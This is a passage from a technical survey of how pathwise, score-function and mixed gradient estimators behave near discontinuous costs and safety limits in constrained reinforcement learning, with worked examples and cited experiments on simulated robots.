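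With small enough plain gradient steps, the ramp isn't as bad as the jump. Near the balance point, nine updates in ten raise the vehicle's speed a little and the tenth lowers it a lot, and over a long run these average out correctly. But training code often limits the size of each update. Suppose the agent clips the combined gradient of reward and penalty to between −1 and 1. At a mean of 0.836, about 90% of updates are then +1 and 10% are −1, so the speed rises on average. Even at a mean of 1, where samples land on the ramp most often, 67% of batches miss it, so the average update is still about +0.34, and no increase in λ can reverse it. The clipped run passes the limit and keeps accelerating, much like the run with the jump.

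### Experiments on costs with jumps

Suh and colleagues compared the estimators on small simulated tasks with collisions and friction. They also tested a mixture that gives the pathwise estimator less weight where it disagrees with the score-function estimator. Each task minimises a single cost, with no separate safety limit or multiplier, so the experiments concern jumps in general rather than constrained learning.

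The momentum-transfer task is the closest match to a safety boundary. A ball strikes a bar on a pivot, and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Aiming for more transfer eventually makes the ball miss the bar, and the cost jumps. Up to that edge, the cost slopes down towards it, so the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. With noise in the action, some samples miss and return high costs, so the average cost has a local minimum at a safe distance from the edge. The score-function run and the mixed run both converged to that minimum. The pathwise run crossed the edge into the high-cost region and never recovered.

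In the ball-with-wall task, the agent tries to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall, which absorbs energy when the ball hits it. The cost is flat over one range of throws. The pathwise run stalled there, but the score-function and mixed runs reached the minimum, helped by noisy throws outside the flat range.

The friction task is to find a sequence of forces that, applied to one object, drags another to a goal. The pathwise run improved fastest at first, but after a few iterations it crossed the point where the object slides off, and its performance quickly got worse. The other two runs succeeded.

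The tennis task trains a linear policy with 21 parameters to move a paddle over 200 time steps and bounce incoming balls to a target. The simulator computed the exact time of each impact, so its derivatives were correct for each trajectory. The score-function and mixed runs found policies that worked from a range of starting positions, while the pathwise policy still missed many balls. Correct derivatives for each trajectory were not enough, because a small change in the paddle's movement can determine whether it hits the ball at all.

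In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed the pathwise failures. In the ball-with-wall task with 1,000 samples, they found that most of the pathwise error near the collisions came from bias, with little from variance. This supports Suh and colleagues' explanation that the two estimators reach different minima because one of them follows a different landscape.

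It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Onoda's group also trained simulated robots on the standard tasks CartPole, Hopper and Ant, and raised the contact stiffness in Hopper and Ant to make collisions harsher. A method that controlled variance but didn't test for jumps matched or beat the alternatives. They concluded that variance, rather than bias, was the main obstacle on these tasks. However, these simulators treat contact as a stiff but continuous force. The tasks also have no 0/1 violation cost, so they don't test the strict jump that a safety limit can introduce even when the physics has none.

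### Putting the boundary term back

The boundary term has a known formula, so it can be computed separately and added to the pathwise estimate. This is easy for the vehicle because the boundary is a single noise value. The formula φ(ε\*)/σ gives the term without any sampling, and adding it makes the penalty work again.

With more than one source of noise, the boundary becomes a surface, and the algorithm has to average over it. In *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) split the space of noise values into regions where the outcome is smooth. They apply the pathwise estimator inside each region and add an integral over the surfaces between regions, which makes the sum unbiased. If a surface is flat, the algorithm can sample a point on it by drawing all the noise values but one, solving for the last value that puts the point on the surface, and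 weighting the result by that value's density.

Their tests concerned statistical inference, where the task is to fit a distribution to data, rather than control. One model, of a controller that switches an air conditioner on and off, had 41 unknown quantities and 80 if-statements. The uncorrected pathwise method settled at worse values on this model, possibly because of its bias, and the corrected one did not. Across three models, at the smaller of two step sizes, the average variance of the corrected estimates was between about 36 and 540,000 times lower than that of the score-function estimates. Each corrected step took up to 1.72 times as long as an uncorrected one. A more serious limitation is that the method requires flat boundaries in the space of noise values, a fixed number of random draws, and a program without loops. A robot's trajectory over hundreds of steps of nonlinear physics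 does not meet these requirements.

*Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem with Teg, a programming language that differentiates an integral before sampling it. Ordinary software for automatic differentiation first replaces the integral with a sum over samples, then differentiates the sum. This loses the boundary term, because each if-statement in the sum has a derivative of 0. In Teg, the derivative of a jump is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Teg changes variables until it can integrate the spike away, then samples the ordinary expression that remains.

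In one of their demonstrations, an optimiser moved coloured triangles to imitate a photograph. When each triangle had a single colour and the software ignored the boundary term, the derivative with respect to position was always 0, so no triangle moved. Another demonstration designed a bungee system from two cords whose resistance changes abruptly when they stretch too far. The design had to minimise the duration and acceleration of the jump, with a hard constraint that the jumper must not hit the ground. The final loss was 5.50 with the boundary term and 101.53 without it. This problem is constrained, but the discontinuity was in the behaviour of the cords, not in the safety constraint.

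Teg requires the condition in each if-statement to come from a differentiable function with a known inverse, which the programmer may have to supply. The number of loop iterations must also be fixed in advance, and the program can grow considerably as the number of jumps increases. Later work has relaxed some of the practical limits. *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Michel, Mu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language that can compile parts of such a program separately. *Automatic Sampling for Discontinuities in Differentiable Shaders* (2025) presents a method that finds and samples the boundaries in graphics programs without hand-written routines for each shape.

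A closer parallel to a safety limit over time is a barrier option in finance, which can become worthless if a share price falls below a set level. Its payoff therefore jumps at that level. In *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs*, Lakshtanov (2026) derives a correction to the pathwise estimate for simulations driven by normal noise. For each if-statement, the algorithm moves a simulated path along one direction in the noise until it reaches the boundary, then runs the model just to either side of the boundary to measure the jump. In a test with the share price at 80.1, the barrier at 80 and very little time left, the pathwise estimate of the option's sensitivity to the share price was 0.35. The corrected estimate was 3.24, and a reference calculation gave 3.26.

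The correction takes 2 to 10 extra runs of the model for each boundary that matters on a path. Lakshtanov reports that a screening test can skip 70–80% of them. If the same figures held for an agent that checks a speed limit at each of 200 steps, every sampled episode would need about 80 to 600 extra simulations. That might be acceptable with a fast simulator, but an agent that learns from a physical robot can't replay an episode with slightly different noise.

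All these corrections also require the program to identify the boundary. A speed limit is easy to write down, but the set of actions that lead to a collision ten seconds later usually isn't. When a jump's location is unknown, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes an estimator that keeps the pathwise gradient and adds a score-function estimate of the part that gradient misses.

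## How gradient noise affects staying within the limit

Gradient estimates that are correct on average can still take a policy over its limit if they are noisy. Suppose noisy updates leave the vehicle's mean speed normally distributed around the best allowed value, 0.836, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average reward stays the same because the reward is linear in the speed. But moving above 0.836 raises the violation rate more than moving equally far below lowers it, so the average rate rises from the 5% limit to 7.1%. With a limit of 0.1%, the best mean speed would be 0.691, and the same scatter would nearly triple the average violation rate. In both cases, a policy saved at a random moment would have a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

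Noise in the score-function estimator comes from the randomness of the actions and the size of the outcome, while noise in the pathwise estimator comes from how steeply the outcome changes with the action.

### Noise in the score-function estimator

Suh and colleagues bound the variance for an agent that acts for H steps and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each action. With N sampled episodes,

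variance ≤ (B_V² B_π² / N) · Hn/σ²

Here n is the dimension of the noise, B_V is the largest total cost an episode can have, and B_π bounds how far a small change in the parameters can move an action. The factor Hn appears because the estimator adds up a score for every noise value in the episode, including those that had little effect on the outcome. The bound does not depend on the slopes of the cost or the dynamics, so a steep cost or a jump does not increase it.

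B_V can also depend on the horizon H. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, a 200-step episode can have a total cost of 200, and the bound grows with the cube of H. If an episode's total cost is 1 when it has at least one violation and 0 otherwise, B_V stays at 1.

The factor 1/σ² makes the bound grow without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives*, point out a similar problem with a finite set of actions. If the parameters are the action probabilities, the score of an action with probability θ is 1/θ, so an action with a probability of 1% has a score of 100 when the agent draws it. This is awkward for constrained problems because one limit may call for randomness in only a single state, so almost all the probabilities may have to approach 0 or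 1. A softmax keeps the scores bounded, but its gradient shrinks as an action's probability approaches zero, which slows learning near such a policy.

### Stiffness and chaos in the pathwise estimator

Many simulators model contact as a stiff spring that pushes two overlapping objects apart with a force of k times the overlap. The slope of that force is k, so a stiffer spring gives steeper gradients during contact. Suh and colleagues tested the effect on a task in which one block pushes another towards a goal over 200 steps. With k = 10, the pathwise run did better than the score-function run, and with k = 1,000 it did worse. A shorter time step can reduce the problem but makes the simulation take longer.

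Long episodes can make a pathwise gradient very large or very small, even when each step has only a mild effect. To find how an early action affects a late cost, the chain rule multiplies the effects of each state on the next. If every step magnifies small differences by 10%, then 200 steps magnify them about 190 million times. If every step shrinks them by 10%, almost no gradient is left. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), small differences grow exponentially while the states stay within bounds. Suh and colleagues found that as the horizon grew, the variance of the double pendulum's pathwise gradient overtook that of its score-function gradient.

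Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured the same effect with a neural-network policy on Ant, a simulated walking robot, and found that the variance of the pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. In an 8-step test, however, the cost averaged over the policy's randomness varied smoothly with the parameters. The true gradient can therefore be modest even when individual samples are extreme. Averaging N samples reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so keeping the error fixed takes exponentially more samples as the number of steps grows.

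A one-dimensional example in the same paper shows why the score-function estimator can do better here. The cost is a shallow parabola with a ripple of height 0.1, and the input has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Raising the ripple's frequency makes the slopes steeper, but the cost stays within 0.1 of the parabola. The variance of the pathwise estimate grew with the frequency, while the variance of an estimate that used only cost values stayed about the same. Metz and colleagues add that such estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, which matches the factor n in the bound above.

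Changing the network does not necessarily help. Recurrent neural networks feed their own state back in at every step. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that in all the popular designs of these networks, the gradients diverge if the states settle into a chaotic pattern.

Stiffness may affect the cost gradient more than the reward gradient. If the limit is on collision force, for example, the cost depends on the moments of contact, when the slopes are steepest. The pathwise estimate of ∇J_C can then be much noisier than the estimate of ∇J from the same episodes, and the multiplier λ scales up both the cost gradient and its noise.

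### Shorter windows with a critic at the end

The usual remedy is to apply the chain rule over a short window and let a critic estimate the rest. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, introduced the best-known version, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC). For a window of h steps, the policy maximises the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r_{h−1} + γʰV(s_h)

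where V is a critic that predicts the future reward from the state at the end of the window. The algorithm runs many simulations in parallel, differentiates this sum through the simulator, and updates the policy once. It then trains the critic on the same data and starts the next window where the last one stopped. No gradient passes from one window to the next.

In an illustration with a simulated humanoid, the full task lasted 1,000 steps, and differentiating through all of them gave a gradient with a norm above a million. The short window lasted 32 steps, so differences that grew by 10% per step would be magnified only about 21 times. When Xu and colleagues varied a single policy weight, the full objective was jagged and the short-window objective was smooth. On a muscle-driven humanoid with more than 150 actions, SHAC cut training time more than 17-fold compared with the best established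 reinforcement-learning method. These tasks had a single reward and no separate cost limit.

SHAC reduces the variance but can introduce bias. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) notes that cutting the chain without a critic biases the gradient and makes it harder to credit actions for distant results. A critic helps, but its slope can be wrong even where its predicted value is accurate. A collision 50 steps after an action, beyond the end of the window, can affect that action's gradient only through the critic's slope. A 0/1 cost inside the window still has a slope of zero, so a shorter window does not restore the missing boundary term.

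Later variants change the critic or leave out further parts of the gradient. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) trains a flying robot to pass through gaps. It starts with a critic from an earlier training phase and treats the robot's observations as constants when differentiating. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) optimises a system's physical design together with its policy. In the practical version of its method, gradients pass through the final state of the window but not through the critic's direct dependence on the design.

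Camera images add another source of noise. In *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025), SHAC failed to learn effective locomotion in 3D tasks when its gradients passed through the image rendering. D.VA, which doesn't use differentiable rendering, did better and generally had smaller gradients. Episodes that end early are a related problem because they make the total reward jump. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) combines a differentiable window with a critic and uses a smooth function at the boundary where an episode would end, so the policy gets a gradient away from that boundary before crossing it.

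### Rare violations

For the vehicle, we can calculate how many samples the score-function estimator needs. One sample contributes

X = c(a) · ε/σ

which is zero unless ε exceeds ε\*, the noise value at the speed limit. Its average is the true gradient, φ(ε\*)/σ. Let p be the probability of a violation. Integration by parts gives the average of the square:

E[X²] = (1/σ²) ∫ ε² φ(ε) dε, from ε\* to infinity = [ε\*φ(ε\*) + p]/σ²

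The variance of X is this quantity minus the squared average, φ(ε\*)²/σ². The average of N samples has a standard error of √(Var(X)/N). Setting that equal to a fraction r of the true gradient and solving for N gives

N = (1/r²) · [(ε\*φ(ε\*) + p)/φ(ε\*)² − 1]

The noise level σ has cancelled out, so making the policy more or less random while keeping it on the limit does not help. For a relative error of 10%, r = 0.1 and 1/r² = 100:

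| Limit | ε\* | φ(ε\*) | Bracket | Samples needed | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.103 | 19.6 | about 2,000 | about 100 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.0267 | 100 | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.00337 | 1,005 | about 100,000 | about 100 |

At each limit, the agent needs about 100 violations to estimate the gradient to within 10%. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a physical vehicle would have to break the speed limit about 100 times for each estimate.

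The variance bound of Suh and colleagues does not show this problem, because at σ = 0.1 it is 100 per sample for every limit. As the limit tightens from 5% to 0.1%, the actual variance falls from about 21 to 1.1, but the true gradient falls faster, from 1.03 to 0.034. The multiplier that balances the reward then has to rise from 0.97 to about 30, which scales the noise back up.

Baselines do little to reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient of the violation rate. The best constant baseline reduces it from about 1,970 to 1,510 at the 5% limit, and only from about 100,500 to 99,300 at the 0.1% limit. The multiplier update relies on an estimate of the violation rate itself, and estimating that rate to within 10% takes almost as many samples as estimating its gradient.

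Suppose the agent uses batches of 100 samples and the violation limit is 0.1%. About 90% of batches contain no violation and give a cost gradient of exactly zero, so the score-function estimator has the same empirical bias as the pathwise estimator on a steep ramp.

Clipping the combined gradient to between −1 and 1 again lets the speed rise past the limit, but here it stops rising once about half of the batches contain a violation. The violation rate is then 0.7%, seven times the limit, and a larger λ cannot reduce it.

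### Weak derivatives

The score is one way around the fact that nobody can draw actions from ∇p. Weak derivatives, also called measure-valued derivatives, are another. Since p always integrates to 1, the positive and negative parts of ∇p have equal areas. Scaling each part to an area of 1 gives two distributions that a computer can sample:

∇E[f(a)] = K · (E[f(a⁺)] − E[f(a⁻)])

where a⁺ comes from the positive part, a⁻ from the negative part, and K is the area of either part before scaling. The estimator compares the outcomes of two actions, and f does not have to be continuous.

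For the vehicle, K is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 4.0. The a⁺ speeds all lie above the mean and the a⁻ speeds below it. At the 5% limit, 26% of a⁺ speeds and no a⁻ speeds are violations, so the gradient is 4.0 × 0.26, or 1.03, as before. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 290 pairs, compared with 2,000 score-function samples. At the 0.1% limit, it takes about 12,000 pairs instead of 100,000 samples. But most of the reduction is in harmless samples, and the pairs still include about 74 violations at the 5% limit and 99 at the 0.1% limit.

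Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad applied the idea to constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in a paper first written in 2004. At selected steps, the method adds a hypothetical second copy of the process, called a phantom, in which the agent took a different action. Both then follow the same policy until they reach the same state and action at the same time. After that their expected costs are equal, so only the difference up to that point matters. The gradient is a weighted average of these differences. The same calculation works for the reward and for each cost.

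Simulating a phantom requires the transition probabilities, which the agent may not know. The paper's method instead freezes the phantom at its starting state and action until the real process reaches that pair. The real trajectory then serves as the phantom's future, so no extra simulation is needed. The method corrects for the waiting time by subtracting the estimated average cost for each step of the wait.

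In a test with two states and three actions, the true gradient had entries between −46 and 68. With 1,000 steps of data per estimate, the variances were between about 1 and 8 for the frozen-phantom estimates and between about 89,000 and 593,000 for the score-function estimates. With 10,000 steps, the score-function variances were about ten times larger, because this version of the estimator keeps adding up scores along a single trajectory.

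The comparison probably overstates the advantage for current methods. The authors describe no baseline for the score-function estimator. Costs in the test were as large as 500 in absolute value and their average was far from zero, so subtracting the average would probably have removed much of the noise. The authors say the gap applies to learning in real time from one continuous trajectory. They report that the score-function estimator works extremely well when the agent can run separate, independent episodes for each update, and most constrained reinforcement learning in simulators is closer to this case.

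The paper also describes how noise can become bias in constrained training. Its algorithm multiplies the gradient of the cost by λ + ρB, where B is the current excess over the limit and ρ is a fixed penalty weight. If the agent estimates B and the gradient from the same batch, their errors are correlated. When a batch has unusually many violations, both estimates are too high, so the product is too large on average even though each estimate is unbiased. For the vehicle with batches of 100, this has the same effect on the penalty as raising the measured violation rate by about one percentage point. That makes the update more cautious, unless λ falls to compensate. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the batch size N grows, and using separate batches for the two estimates would remove it.

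### How many episodes make an update safe

The calculations so far concern the accuracy of a gradient. An engineer may care more about whether the next policy will stay within the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm whose every intermediate policy should be safe, where "safe" means that its average cost is within the limit. Let G = J_C − d be the excess over the limit. Each update chooses new parameters θ′ that maximise

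∇J · (θ′ − θ) − ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2h)

subject to αhG + ∇J_C · (θ′ − θ) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0

where h is a step size and α controls how quickly the policy may approach the limit. The squared term in the constraint allows for the cost gradient changing during the step. With exact gradients and a small enough h, a safe policy always leads to another safe policy. When the constraint affects the step, the solution usually has the form

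θ′ = θ + h/(1 + u) · [∇J − u∇J_C]

This resembles a Lagrangian update, but the algorithm calculates the multiplier u from scratch at each update and takes a smaller step when u is large. It therefore avoids the lag that makes an ordinary multiplier overshoot.

With estimated gradients, safety depends on the number of episodes. The same authors give the fuller statement in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025). Suppose the estimated excess Ĝ is negative, so the current policy appears safe. Let s be the length of the step and L a bound on how fast the cost gradient changes. The room for error is

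M = [(1 − αh)|Ĝ| + ½(1/h − L)s²]/(1 + s)

If all N episodes come from the current policy, the next policy is safe with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ when

N ≥ 2A² log(2/δ)/M² and N ≥ 2mB² log(2m/δ)/M²

Here m is the number of parameters, A bounds the total cost of one episode, and B bounds each component of the gradient estimate from one episode. The first condition makes the estimate of the cost accurate enough, and the second does the same for the estimate of the cost's gradient.

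Halving M quadruples the number of episodes required. Near the best policy, which usually lies on the limit, both |Ĝ| and the step length approach zero, so the required number grows without bound. The number of episodes required by the second condition also grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, which makes the condition impractical for large neural networks. There is also a statistical weakness, because M is computed from the same episodes as the estimates, whereas the inequality behind the bound, in its standard form, requires a tolerance fixed in advance.

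Even the first condition is strict for the vehicle. If its violation rate is 4%, the limit is 5%, and the step is tiny, then M is about 0.01, and with δ = 0.025 the condition requires about 80,000 samples. With a rate of 0.05% and a limit of 0.1%, it requires about 35 million. The bound uses only the largest possible cost and does not account for the low variance of rare violations. A normal approximation with the actual variance gives about 2,000 samples in the first case.

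Mestres and colleagues tested the first version on a simulated robot that moves to a target past five obstacles in 50 steps. A point robot could move in any direction and started with a safe policy. A second robot had to steer and usually started with an unsafe one. The comparison methods were an ordinary Lagrangian method with two starting values of λ, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues. All of them used the same score-function estimates. The table gives the share of policies during training that appeared safe, with the final average return in brackets:

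| Method | Point robot | Steered robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% (−52.99) | 2.17% (−60.54) |
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% (−55.53) | 83.28% (−60.66) |
| CPO | 99.88% (−41.33) | 99.72% (−61.52) |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96% (−39.95) | 99.83% (−48.01) |

The new method had the highest return on both robots, but its safety record was only slightly better than CPO's. The theory does not explain this record. For the point robot's policy, which had 800 parameters, the second condition with δ = 0.025 requires about 17,700 × (B/M)² episodes per update, but the test used 100. Even with 10 episodes, fewer than 0.4% of the policies appeared unsafe, and with 400 none did. The authors take this as a sign that their bounds are conservative.

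A "safe" policy in this test could still collide often. Each step on an obstacle carried a penalty of 0.99, and each step elsewhere could offset up to 0.01 of the total. Over 50 steps, ignoring the discount, staying within the limit guarantees only that the robot avoids the obstacles in at least half of its episodes. The same reasoning gives no guarantee for the steered robot, given the values used there.

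The follow-up paper reduces the need for new data by reusing episodes from earlier policies. It weights each old episode by how likely its actions are under the current policy relative to the policy that generated it. Over a long episode this weight is a product of many ratios, so its variance can be enormous. In a navigation test, reusing old episodes with the full weights worked about as well as using only new ones. With the weights clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the agent learned in fewer updates and stayed safe. This version worked best, but the guarantee doesn't cover it, because the guarantee relies on unbiased estimates and clipped weights generally give biased ones.

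## Combining the two estimators near a jump

An agent that can compute both estimates can take a weighted average of them. It can give most of the weight to the pathwise estimate where the cost is smooth, and shift weight to the score-function estimate as the policy approaches a jump.

### Weighting by variance

Let g₁ be the pathwise estimate and g₀ the score-function estimate. The combined estimate is

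ĝ = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, with α between 0 and 1

If the two have uncorrelated errors and variances V₁ and V₀, the variance of ĝ is

Var(ĝ) = α²V₁ + (1 − α)²V₀

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives αV₁ = (1 − α)V₀, so the best weight is

α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁)

This rule is called inverse-variance weighting. If V₀ is 4 and V₁ is 1, the pathwise estimate gets 80% of the weight and ĝ has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than both V₀ and V₁. The agent does not know the true variances, so it estimates them from the spread within each batch.

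Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, used this rule to train controllers inside a learned model of a physical system. Their algorithm, total propagation, recalculates the weight at every step as it works backwards through a trajectory, so it can use pathwise gradients over short stretches and rely on the score function where chaos makes longer pathwise gradients useless. In one version of a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, learning succeeded in 74% of 100 runs with the pathwise estimator, 96% with the score-function estimator and 99% with the combination. For balancing a unicycle, the success rates were 80%, 47% and 94%, in the same order. Both tasks had smooth costs.

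For the vehicle's reward, the rule rightly gives all the weight to the pathwise estimate, which has no variance. But the pathwise estimate of the cost gradient has no variance either, so it also gets all the weight, and the combined cost gradient is 0 instead of 1.03.

The steep ramp, 0.001 wide, causes nearly the same failure. One pathwise sample has a variance of about 1,030, compared with 21 for the score-function estimator. With these true variances, the pathwise weight α would be only 2%. But in the 90% of 100-sample batches that miss the ramp, the measured pathwise variance is 0 and α is 1. When one sample lands on the ramp, the measured variance is 10,000 and α falls to 0.002. The agent therefore relies entirely on the pathwise estimate when it is 0 and gives it almost no weight otherwise, and the combined estimate averages about 0.10.

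### AoBG: a cap based on disagreement

The mixed estimator that Suh and colleagues tested on tasks with collisions and friction is called the alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG). At each update, the agent

1. computes g₁ and g₀ from separate sets of trajectories, so that their errors are independent;
2. measures their disagreement, B = ‖g₁ − g₀‖;
3. calculates a bound e on the error of g₀ that should hold with a chosen probability;
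4. picks the α that minimises the measured variance while keeping e + αB ≤ γ.

The threshold γ is the largest error the engineer will accept. The combined estimate lies a distance αB from g₀, and g₀ lies within e of the true gradient, so the total error is at most e + αB. If α_V is the inverse-variance weight, the solution is

α = α_V if α_V B ≤ γ − e, and α = (γ − e)/B otherwise

If e exceeds γ, there are too few samples to guarantee the accuracy, so the method sets α to 0. A very large γ gives ordinary inverse-variance weighting.

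For the vehicle at its 5% limit, with 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, e is about 0.48 and B is about 1.03. If γ is below 0.48, the agent uses only the score-function estimate. If γ is 1, α is about 0.5 and the cost gradient is about half its true size, so λ has to double to compensate. If γ is above about 1.5, the cap has no effect and the penalty disappears.

The right threshold γ depends on the problem and the batch size. At the 0.1% limit, the true cost gradient is only 0.034, so a γ of 1 would again give the pathwise estimate all the weight. With 100 samples at the 5% limit, e is about 1.9, and any γ below that rules out the pathwise estimate. The bound e is partly a guess, because the formula requires a maximum for the size of one sample's gradient, and normal noise has no maximum. Suh and colleagues treat that maximum as a setting to tune.

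### DDCG: comparing slopes with outcomes

Onoda and colleagues use a different check in their Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG). If outcomes vary widely across a batch, the slopes should be able to account for the variation. When they can't, the outcome probably has a jump, or a steep section that the samples missed. The test is

v̂ + e_v ≥ 2(1 − τ) Var[f]/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖²

Here v̂ is the measured variance of the slopes, ḡ is their average, and e_v allows for error in v̂. Var[f] is the variance of the outcomes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The tolerance τ, which the paper calls c, is 0.3 in all the main tests. The agent uses the inverse-variance weight if the inequality holds; otherwise α is 0 and the agent uses only the score-function estimate.

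The test comes from a quadratic approximation. If the outcome has curvature L in each of D dimensions, the slopes have variance L²Dσ² and the outcomes have variance σ²‖ḡ‖² + ½L²Dσ⁴. Eliminating L gives the test as an equality with τ = 0. An expansion in Hermite polynomials shows that, with normal noise and exact averages, the inequality with τ = 0 also holds for any function without jumps whose slopes have finite variance. The tolerance is therefore needed mainly to allow for sampling error.

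The vehicle's violation cost has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Dividing by σ² = 0.01 and multiplying by 1.4 gives 6.65 on the right side of the inequality. The slopes are all 0, so the left side is 0 and the test fails, as it should. For the reward, the right side is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so the test passes and the agent keeps the exact pathwise gradient. The test also works on the steep ramp. Batches that miss the ramp fail the test, and in batches that hit it, the variance rule already gives the pathwise estimate almost no weight.

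DDCG cannot detect a jump that no sample crosses. At the 0.1% limit, most batches of 100 contain no violation, so the outcomes do not vary and the test passes. Falling back on the score-function estimate would not help, since it is also 0 in those batches.

### Experiments on tasks with jumps

Onoda and colleagues compared both safeguards with inverse-variance weighting on the tasks that Suh and colleagues had used. They tuned AoBG's threshold for each task but kept DDCG's tolerance at 0.3:

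| Task | Samples per update | AoBG's γ | Inverse-variance weighting | AoBG | DDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball with wall | 50 | 0.014 | struggled at the jump | succeeded | succeeded |
| Momentum transfer | 50 | 0.2 | struggled at the jump | succeeded | succeeded |
| Soft pushing | 100 | 1,000 | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Soft pushing | 3 | 1,000 | succeeded | slow | succeeded |
| Stiff pushing | 10 | 10⁷ or 10⁸ (the paper gives both) | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
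| Friction | 100 | 30,000 | stalled | succeeded | succeeded |
| Friction | 5 | 30,000 | stalled | got worse | succeeded |
| Tennis | 1,000 | 1,000 | stalled | succeeded | succeeded |

With small batches, AoBG often discarded pathwise gradients that would have helped. For soft pushing with three samples, it performed well only with a γ above roughly 50,000, but a value that large made it fail at tennis. DDCG solved the pushing, friction and tennis tasks with any tolerance from 0.1 to 0.9.

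One reason for the difference is that AoBG's check relies on the score-function gradient, which gets noisier as the number of dimensions grows, while DDCG's check uses only the variance of the outcomes and the slopes. In a linear test problem with 128 dimensions, AoBG's statistic needed about 65 times as many samples as DDCG's to reach the same relative precision.

In stiff pushing, both safeguards produced weights close to the inverse-variance ones. The team had expected the hard collisions to bias the pathwise estimate, but the stiffness mostly added noise, which inverse-variance weighting already handles.

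### Weighting each step separately

Onoda and colleagues then tested whether standard robotics tasks need a jump detector. Their method, IVW-H, calculates a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and action dimension. Many copies of the robot run in parallel, and the spread across copies gives the variances without extra simulation. The algorithm combines the two gradients for each action, then passes the result back through the policy network. A noisy gradient at one step therefore does not reduce the pathwise weight at other steps.

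IVW-H is a simpler relative of the method in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Scalable Composite Policy Gradient Estimators* (Parmas, Seno and Aoki, 2023). Adding that method to Dreamer, an algorithm that trains policies inside a learned model, made it work reliably over long simulated horizons where ordinary Dreamer failed. Onoda and colleagues expect the full method to outperform IVW-H wherever engineers can implement it efficiently.

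The main robotics tests used contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for the four-legged Ant and 50 times stiffer for the one-legged Hopper. IVW-H earned the most reward on both. On Ant, ordinary inverse-variance weighting clearly beat either estimator alone. On Hopper, the score-function estimator beat the pathwise one, and inverse-variance weighting also did well. On CartPole, which has no such contacts, every method except the score-function estimator reached a similar reward. AoBG did not outperform inverse-variance weighting on Ant or Hopper for any tested γ from 10 to a million.

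### Bias or noise as the practical obstacle

Onoda and colleagues argue, partly from the AoBG result, that bias did not hold the policies back. If it had, they say, some value of γ should have corrected it and improved the reward. But a small γ also makes AoBG rely on the score-function estimator, which did poorly on Ant, so the extra noise could have cancelled any gain from removing bias. DDCG would have been a better check, but they did not run it on these tasks. Still, policies trained without any jump detection did well, so any remaining bias did not prevent learning.

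*Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, 2023) provides further evidence that noise matters. It uses spectral normalization, which limits how much a learned model can magnify small differences. This greatly reduced the variance of the pathwise gradients, and the resulting policies matched or beat those trained with other estimators, including the score-function estimator.

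Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, attribute more of the problem to empirical bias from stiff contact. Their algorithm adjusts the length of the differentiated window to avoid such contact. Across five locomotion tasks it earned 40% more reward than PPO, and on Ant the adaptive window accounted for most of the improvement over SHAC's fixed one. But these results don't separate the effects of bias and noise, because avoiding stiff contact reduces both. Their error measure, the distance between the pathwise and score-function averages in a finite batch, also mixes the two.

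The clearest evidence that the pathwise method's performance depends on the task comes from *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization* (Son, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). With ordinary contact settings, the method did best on Ant and Hopper. Son and colleagues also trained a self-driving car to control the speed of the human-driven cars behind it, a task in which each extra lane adds discontinuities. The pathwise method performed well with two and four lanes but poorly with ten. Son and colleagues suggest that a learned critic helped it cope with the smaller number of jumps in the two- and four-lane versions.

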